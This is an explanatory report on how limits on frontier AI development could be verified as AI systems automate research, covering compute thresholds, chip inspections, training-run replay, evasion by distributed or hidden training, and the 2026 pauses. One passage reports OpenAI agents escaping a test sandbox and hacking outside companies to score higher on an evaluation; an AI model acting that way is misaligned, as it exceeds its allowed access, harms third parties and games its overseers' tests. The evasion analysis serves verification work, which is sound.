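# Verifying limits on AI development when AI systems do the research

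## How frontier AI is built and what verifying a limit means

A limit on AI development is a rule, in a treaty, a law or a company's own policy, that restricts how capable AI systems become or how quickly they improve. Verifying a limit means checking that whoever accepted the rule is keeping it. Most proposals for verification start from the large training run, a planned computation that produces or updates a model, because it uses thousands of chips for weeks and the developer can announce it in advance. Since about 2025, however, AI systems have taken over a growing part of the research done before and between those runs. This research goes on around the clock in many small jobs on the developer's own computers, so a verifier who waits for a declared run may see little of it.

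### From experiment to deployed model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build them in overlapping stages that feed into one another.

Developers start with experiments, trying changes on a small model, such as a new way of filtering text, and keeping the few that help. In pre-training, a large model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned) to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating these attempts is inference, which means running a model to get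 outputs, so much of this stage can look from outside like running a model for customers. Throughout development, the developer runs evaluations to test what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. The developer then deploys the model to customers or to its own staff. Staff may get a model well before the public does, and this internal deployment matters because the model can start work on its successor the day researchers get it.

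OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide research labour into deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results, and communicating them. When people do this labour, only running jobs takes up many chips, but if AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) do the rest, coding and analysis also use chip time.

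Progress draws on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips that can do it; algorithms are the methods of training and running models; data is what the models learn from. A rough formula treats compute and algorithms as multiplying:

effective compute = compute spent × algorithmic efficiency

If a better method halves the computation needed to reach a given ability, a developer gains as much from it as from doubling its chips. A cap on the size of training runs therefore limits the computation a developer can use in each run, but not the efficiency of its methods. Developers improve that efficiency through experiments, which use research compute, the chip time that goes to experiments and to AI systems doing research.

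The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes compute as the input that outsiders can monitor most easily. Frontier work needs a great deal of it, and it consists of physical chips in large buildings, which an inspector can find and count and a government can withhold. Few firms have it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy. But an inspector who has counted the chips still does not know what they are computing.

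### Verification, detection and error

The Board defines verification broadly, as the ability of one party to attest to what another party does. Between rivals, it helps to define it more precisely, as the verifier (the party that checks) gaining justified confidence that the prover (the party under the limit) is complying. Confidence is justified if it rests on evidence that would have been different had the prover cheated.

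Detection establishes less than verification does. A satellite photograph may reveal an undeclared data centre, but it does not establish that a declared data centre is doing only what its owner claims, or that no other undeclared data centre exists. A verifier has to establish both. A lack of alarms is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the monitor would have caught a violation. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* treats detectability as the lower standard and still rates it as much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and their inputs also have ordinary uses.

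Any monitor will sometimes miss violations and sometimes raise false alarms about people who kept the rule. When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 computing jobs a day, ten of them forbidden, and judges 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag about ten forbidden jobs and about a hundred innocent ones, so about 9 percent of its alarms are real. The verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it will then miss more forbidden jobs.

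A cheater who runs thousands of forbidden jobs gives a verifier thousands of chances to catch one, but those extra chances don't help if the cheater has found a disguise that works every time. A verifier can miss some jobs as long as it catches any programme large enough to matter, early enough for the other parties to respond. These thresholds are harder to set for AI research than for missiles, because there is no settled measure of how much a month of hidden research is worth.

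### What a verifier could watch

Most verification schemes start with chips. A verifier can use sales records, inspections and location checks to learn how many chips a prover has and where they are. These checks cannot rule out that the prover rents chips in another jurisdiction, a workaround the Board mentions, and they measure capacity rather than use. Power draw is a closer measure of use. The Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which an owner could add to existing machines. These devices measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data they exchange, but not what they compute. An analyst may still infer the type of workload from these signals, such as whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers.

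Code and experiment logs reveal far more, including what a researcher was trying to find out, but they are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Models can be evidence too, since a verifier can test successive versions to see whether their abilities improved faster than the declared work would explain. The verifier cannot determine a model's purpose or history from its weights, because current techniques for understanding how frontier systems work internally are inadequate for that, according to the Board.

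The remaining source of evidence is staff, who can answer an auditor's questions. The Board lists four routes to verification: whistleblower protection, human-led audits, tamper-resistant software records and hardware mechanisms. Human witnesses have been valuable in arms control because a large secret programme needs many people. Automated research weakens that safeguard because when agents carry out a project, fewer people are in a position to report it.

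The signals most useful to a verifier also expose the most about the party being verified, which the Board calls the transparency-security tradeoff. Engineers hope to reduce this tradeoff with chips that could prove a fact about a computation without disclosing the rest. Experts disagree widely on whether such chips could be made good enough for use between states. Some think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and others think it is impossible.

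### Automated AI research in late 2026

Automated AI research means AI systems choosing, coding, running and interpreting the experiments that improve later AI systems. Its most complete form is what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. No developer has shown this. According to evidence up to late 2026, AI research is heavily but only partly automated, the automation is growing fast, and people still choose the direction.

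OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. An hour of agent running time may not produce the same amount of work as an hour of human labour. OpenAI also reported that in the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents produced. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because work that is hard to automate becomes the bottleneck. It aims to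 have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its own risk framework, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was the first model at that level that the company had released to outsiders.

In its June essay, Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On a standing test in which a model must make a small training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. However, the test has a fixed goal and a clear score, and the speed-up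 depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

The evidence on AI systems' research judgement is thinner. In one open-ended project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed about 23 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and its best model beat the human choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models beat the human choice only about 20 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked the first set for its human mistakes, the 64 percent is weak evidence of who has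 better judgement overall. The rise from 51 percent five months earlier is more informative.

Whether all this makes AI progress faster is a separate question, and the answer shifted during the autumn. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, Anthropic placed itself below that threshold. It said research was significantly faster, but it did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The confidential version was less firm. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

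In a May review, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR access, and from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff worked with internal data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though they called that figure very uncertain. Anthropic staff told them that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous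 contributions. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the finding because one model, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he gets about 1.4 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports this objection and the reply of the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, that test scores were only the part of METR's case that readers could see. Shlegeris is right, but this means that readers cannot fully check the case. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*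 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Anthropic has since given up its August position that AI had not doubled the pace. Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, the company puts itself over its own threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Even a true doubling would fall well short of full automation. By Anthropic's index, Claude led about a quarter of the research work in August, with people supervising.

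An invited assessor with eleven weeks and unusual access could only place the speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If a treaty had capped the pace of progress at, say, 1.5 times the old rate, that estimate would not have settled whether the cap had been broken. Outsiders would have known even less. The think tank IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the trend has not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos, an argument that fails once unreleased models are included.

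### Why the question became urgent

In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the company's view, one laboratory could pause at once, but this would achieve little beyond changing who leads. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to check the others, because any that quietly continued could take the lead. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Anthropic pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that such regimes can work, and conceded that they took decades to build. The promise requires little of Anthropic while no means of verification exists, but the company has now named that lack as the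 obstacle.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, afterwards acknowledged that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

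A week after that disclosure, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, counted 1,324 signatures at the time. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The letter does not call for a pause, but its signatories want the ability to slow down later because they think no company or country can realistically do so alone.

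They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who went further in September and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The signatories' own comments, some of which The Decoder collects in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they agreed less than their signatures suggest. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred having a plan to panicking.

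"Pacing" AI development could mean limiting training runs above a certain amount of compute, the use of a new model for research during a waiting period after its training, or the research itself. IFP proposes that governments name the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, governments would steer its chips and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing abilities more widely. Under such a rule, the verifier would need to know what the redirected chips were used for.

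OpenAI's experience in August suggests how much a verifier's findings depend on which chips are counted. On August 7 the company put extra security restrictions on its new model, Astra. In the following week the chips it allotted to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2 percent. Researchers had found other uses for the chips, and the allotment to OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. A verifier who watched only the restricted model would have recorded a deep cut, even though the total number of chips in those workloads hardly changed.

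## Declared training runs above a compute threshold

Proposals to limit AI by treaty usually start from a threshold in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A developer planning a run above the threshold must declare it, and the treaty then either bans the run or allows it under supervision. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four of them set thresholds, and their bans start at levels from 10²⁴ FLOP in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two loosest. Laws now in force require less. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The EU's AI Act attaches extra safety duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two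 weeks of reaching that level or expecting to, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains why regulators chose compute. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider may be able to check it without reading any data, and it rises with a model's cost and abilities.

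### How the checks work

The scheme for verifying a compute threshold goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out how a government could confirm that nobody had used a large stock of chips for a forbidden training run. The verifier first finds out who owns the chips. Fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023, so an international body could count the chips where they are made and keep a directory that tracks each one to its final owner.

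The developer then declares its runs and keeps a training transcript of each one, made up of the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights saved during training. At first the verifier receives only hashes of these files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would change if the file did, so the developer commits to one account of the run without revealing it.

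The chips also produce evidence during the run. At random moments, firmware (the basic software built into a chip) copies the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory and records the copy's hash where the owner cannot alter it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy. The copied weights identify the run, since two different runs would almost never produce the same millions of numbers.

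To test a transcript, the verifier retrains the model over a few short stretches between saved copies. The transcript passes if the result is close enough to the next saved copy. The test can't require an exact match because hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions differ. The replay runs on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, so the data and weights stay secret. Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of this test with forged transcripts, and a state might spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Shavit left finding a replay test that uses little compute and is hard to fool as an open problem.

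Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They confirm the serial numbers, read the recorded hashes and look for tampering. For a run that lasts a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections needed in that year reduces to:

inspections = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here p is the probability of detection that the verifier wants, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year at full speed, which is 4 percent of the chips if the owner has 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of the run's chips will have saved one in any given month, so q is about 3.8 percent. For p to be 90 percent, inspectors must check about 60 chips a year. They must check about 770 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 24,300, nearly a quarter of the owner's chips, for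 one the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP).

The scheme would remain practical for large runs if applied worldwide. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch any run of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier chips at about 20 million by 2026, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. The estimate also assumes that every chip has the logging firmware. Many older chips cannot run it, and Shavit would exempt some others because firmware cannot readily distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling.

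### Six layers of evidence

Any one of these checks may fail, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. Each would help to establish whether declared models were made the way the developer says, whether they have the required properties, whether the known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist.

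| Layer | What the verifier gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival state may not trust |
| Network taps | The data that chips exchange, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with replay | An estimate of total chip use, for comparison with the sum of declared jobs | Needs trusted clusters, and small jobs fall within the margin of error |
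| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

If two independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 75% of the time. But a prover will look for the violation that the verifier is least able to detect, so six good ways of auditing declared chips add little if nobody can find the undeclared ones. States could start fairly soon on the three layers that rely on people, while the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of problems.

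The scheme covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months, with no guarantee that it can verify rules on small jobs inside a large developer. This limit is partly meant to spare ordinary users from surveillance, but it leaves out much of automated research.

### Weekly updates under the limit

This approach works best when a run is large, has a clear beginning and end, needs many closely linked chips, and produces one model that the verifier can identify. Continuous development makes each of these conditions harder to meet, especially the clear end.

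Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer updates its model every week, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train further from the previous week's weights. Each update would occupy about 8,300 H100s for the week at full speed, or about 28,000 at 30 percent of full speed. The verifier knows about the cluster, the developer is honest about every job, and every transcript passes replay. The model's total training compute still reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 20 weeks and 2.6 × 10²⁶ after a year, although the developer has never started a run that it had to declare.

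Shavit foresaw that a developer could cheat by reporting one long run as many short ones. The proposed remedy is to make every run start from random weights that a known procedure generates, so the verifier can confirm that no training came before. This works well if developers normally train from scratch, but it would also forbid legitimate weekly updates to a trained model. A more workable rule would let an update start from trained weights if their hash matches that of a model already on the verifier's list, so each declaration would identify the model it started from.

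Reinforcement learning makes training transcripts harder to protect against forgery. One of Shavit's defences has the developer commit to the training data before the run starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so there is no finished dataset to commit to. Shavit did not see an obvious way around this. Baker and colleagues have since outlined, but not tested, how a verifier might regenerate a sample of the model's attempts by replaying inference as well as training.

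The verifier would also have to deal with many models. A snapshot from one chip does not show whether it came from a huge run or a tiny one, so under Shavit's scheme a developer must keep transcripts for every run that an inspector might sample. A company that trains a few large models a year can do that, but it would be a lot of work for a company whose agents start thousands of small training jobs a day. The verifier would then have to decide which of the resulting models count as versions of the same model.

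### Counting the whole history of a model

Adding up the compute used over a model's whole life closes the gap that splitting creates, provided that the verifier can trace each model to its parent. In the weekly example, the total would reach 10²⁶ in week 20 and the developer would have to report it. The AI Act already counts this way, since its threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training".

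The developer also has to be able to measure the total. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models built by continual learning, gives an example. For each stage of training, the developers multiplied the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed reached. The stages of the larger model added up to about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. If the developers had assumed 30 percent utilisation for every stage, the total would have been less than half as large. This model is far below the threshold under either method, but for a model close to it, the choice of method could decide whether the law applies.

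A lifetime total also never goes down, so in week 21 of the example, even a tiny update to repair a fault would count as training a model above the threshold. If the treaty bans training above the threshold, the developer cannot make the repair. If the treaty only requires monitoring, every later training job on that model must be monitored. The parties may want this, but the threshold then determines only when monitoring begins. The total would be the same whether the developer took 20 weeks or three years to reach it, so it does not show the pace of training.

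Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates in deployed models, with listed exceptions. Under that definition, a thousand failed experiments that led to a better training method would not count, even though the method may matter more than another month of training. Experiments may also need surprisingly little compute. A model that a developer keeps for its own researchers might also go uncounted, depending on whether internal use counts as deployment.

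Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, so a developer could use 10²³ FLOP to make a model that performs far better than 10²³ FLOP would normally allow. The European Commission (2025) guidelines include an annex on training compute. When regulators decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose, they include the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is the right rule if the number is supposed to indicate ability. But it makes the number useless as a record of chips used, because the large model's full compute would be counted again for every small model distilled from it.

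Synthetic data, or training material written by another model, creates a similar debt that is harder to trace. The Commission's count includes the compute used to generate it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But replaying a transcript can confirm which text went into a model but not who or what wrote it. Some of the text may have come from a rival's model or from a public website full of machine-written pages. A workable rule might count the compute for text that the developer deliberately generated for training, ignore other synthetic text, and require the developer to record where each dataset came from. The verifier would then depend on those records.

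Even if training compute were counted perfectly, a fixed threshold would become less informative each year. Rahman cites an estimate that pre-training methods have been improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP run two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May note in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Erben and colleagues conclude that a threshold works best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, but tracks a fixed level of ability poorly over time.

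### Training spread over many small sites

Until recently, a verifier could also count on large runs needing one or a few big buildings, because the chips had to exchange data constantly. New methods loosen that requirement. In the DiLoCo family of algorithms, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites can then exchange compressed summaries of the changes over an ordinary internet connection.

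Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to estimate how much computation an evader could use by splitting a training run across small sites. The simulation limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100s, the level above which the strictest draft treaty requires registration, and allows up to two years of training. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, passing 10²⁵ takes 34 sites and about $31 million, and passing 10²⁴ takes two sites and $1.6 million.

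An evader who spends $3.8 billion on a 10²⁶ run wastes much of the extra training, because copies that train apart drift apart and the small memory at each site keeps the model small. After Rahman's correction for quality, the run produces a model about as good as an ordinary, well-proportioned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ would, which is roughly the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The evader would have broken the law without getting most of the ability that the threshold is a proxy for. At 10²⁴ the loss in quality almost disappears, so a treaty that lowers its threshold to catch small updates also makes the threshold much cheaper to evade.

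These are projections from small experiments. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than 10²⁶. Rahman fitted the main penalties to models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes that the evader has all the fresh training text it needs, but there may be no developer with enough at that scale. Rahman considers the finding that distributed runs can cross the thresholds robust, but the exact numbers at the top end very uncertain.

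The two-year allowance depends on the treaty. At today's pace, a run longer than about four and a half months is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. If a treaty slowed all of these down, as Rahman assumes, an evader could train for two years before a later run would overtake it. Two years would also give inspectors and informers longer to find the sites, and thousands of sites need many technicians, any of whom might talk. Rahman favours a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a registration rule that counts memory as well as speed. Against a state, however, Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak and the other three measures as only moderately effective. Because pre-training is the hardest stage to distribute, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make up weekly updates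 would be easier to spread across sites.

### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the "enforcement breaking point", the scale at which a rule becomes unenforceable. They divide the verifier's work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. The first two tasks get harder fairly slowly as the limit falls, because the verifier deals with chips one by one and could, in the worst case, cut the power or halt production. Finding hidden chips gets much harder, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

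Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite detection starts to fail below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 10,000 H100s. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment large enough for satellites to spot. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unfound if its owner were actively hiding it. Sales records give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unexplained.

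The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on one open-source study of satellite images, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 30 percent of full speed perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, so a site at the limit of detection could reach California's threshold in a year. The 100 H100s in the container could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. A ban at that level cannot be enforced by spotting buildings and would depend almost entirely on the chip registry being complete.

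Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a post announcing their paper, that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run, "or largest required computation", needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This condition matters for automated research, where the largest computation needed may be much smaller than a frontier training run. A commenter added that some advocates of a pause would stop research but still let people use existing models, which would make monitoring harder because the chips would stay on. Continued use would also weaken the last resort in Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, which is to shut down a data centre when a verifier cannot tell what it is doing, because the shutdown would also cut off legitimate users.

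### The pauses of 2026

Despite these weaknesses, companies that slowed down in 2026 did so by holding back particular runs. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* on WPXI. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial in a race".

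These decisions are the best evidence that the standard scheme still has large runs to detect. They matter enough that companies schedule them months ahead and treat postponing them as a sacrifice. A verifier with Shavit's snapshots could have checked Anthropic's claim in December by sampling its chips for traces of a new model of that size.

The work done during the delays would have been harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers moved most of the chips they had freed to other models, as its August figures showed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff at Anthropic had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others were to follow. This must have slowed some of the company's research. But Anthropic also planned to review significant new algorithms for safety before using them in training, so it evidently expected to have some.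 If pre-training methods kept improving threefold a year, starting a run six weeks late would be equivalent to running it on the original date with about 13 percent more compute. This gain is small, but it grows with the length of the pause and would grow faster if AI systems were speeding up the research.

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. A verifier could confirm from the chips that the run had not begun, but only Anthropic could say whether it was satisfied. An agreement to delay pre-training would also have to set the size at which a trial counts as the start of the run, because developers usually test a training recipe at increasing sizes before they commit to the full one.

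## How little compute AI research can need

A developer that postpones its next large training run can keep improving the methods it will use in that run. Whether a verifier would notice depends on how much compute that work takes. Some of the best evidence on this comes from tracing well-known improvements back to the experiments that produced them.

### What 36 innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the most capable open models when they were released, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett compiled the list from the reports on these models and on three earlier models they build on, and included any innovation the developers had adopted, however rarely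 other researchers cited it. The list includes the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and several ways of spreading one model over many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper took. The estimate adds up the training of every model in the paper, including trials that removed one component at a time to see what it contributed. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second), on a scale where an H100 counts as about 1,000. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers trained every model on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

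Capping operations at the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the first cap at roughly 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s running at 30 percent of full speed would perform in about five days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

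The two halves only partly overlap, though. Eighteen of the 36 entries in Barnett's table needed 10²¹ FLOP or less, and nine of those needed almost none. Most of the nine compute the same result as an older method but faster, so a few steps are enough to test them. Some of those steps still took many chips, such as the equivalent of 479 H100s for one method of splitting a model. Barnett found hardware figures for 23 of the 36, and only 11 are known to fit under both caps.

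A hardware cap also allows more compute than it seems to, because a researcher can run the chips for a long time. Eight H100s running for a year at 30 percent of full speed perform about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is more than the reported experiments used for each of 28 of the innovations, although some of the 28 would still need more than eight chips at once.

Innovations have been taking more compute to develop. Among experiments that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more. None of the eight innovations from 2024 used less than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven of them used between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³. If the trends hold until 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still 10 to 100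 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

Most of the study's limits suggest that the research took more compute than it estimates. Barnett counted the compute that researchers reported in successful papers, not the compute used for failed attempts, the earlier work they built on or later trials that showed an idea still worked in bigger models. Those omissions may be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments. Closed laboratories may also make different discoveries using different amounts of compute, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else that happens after pre-training.

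But the figures may overstate how much compute the research needed, because the researchers in the catalogue mostly had plenty of chips and no strong reason to save them. Under a cap, they would run smaller trials, stop poor ones earlier and pick ideas that suit small budgets. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. Half the innovations might have been possible under an even tighter cap.

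### Ideas that pay off only at scale

An experiment that uses little compute can produce an idea without showing that the idea works well in a large model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by measuring each method's compute-equivalent gain. If training with a new method on 10²⁰ FLOP gives as good a model as training with the old method on 10²¹ FLOP, the gain is tenfold.

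An earlier estimate put the total gain from better pre-training methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years and reproduced a gain of less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for methods they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then measured how the gains change with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating these results to a typical 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave a gain of about 350-fold. The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together make up 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach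 and colleagues could account for. They use the term "scale-dependent" for innovations like these, whose gains grow with compute.

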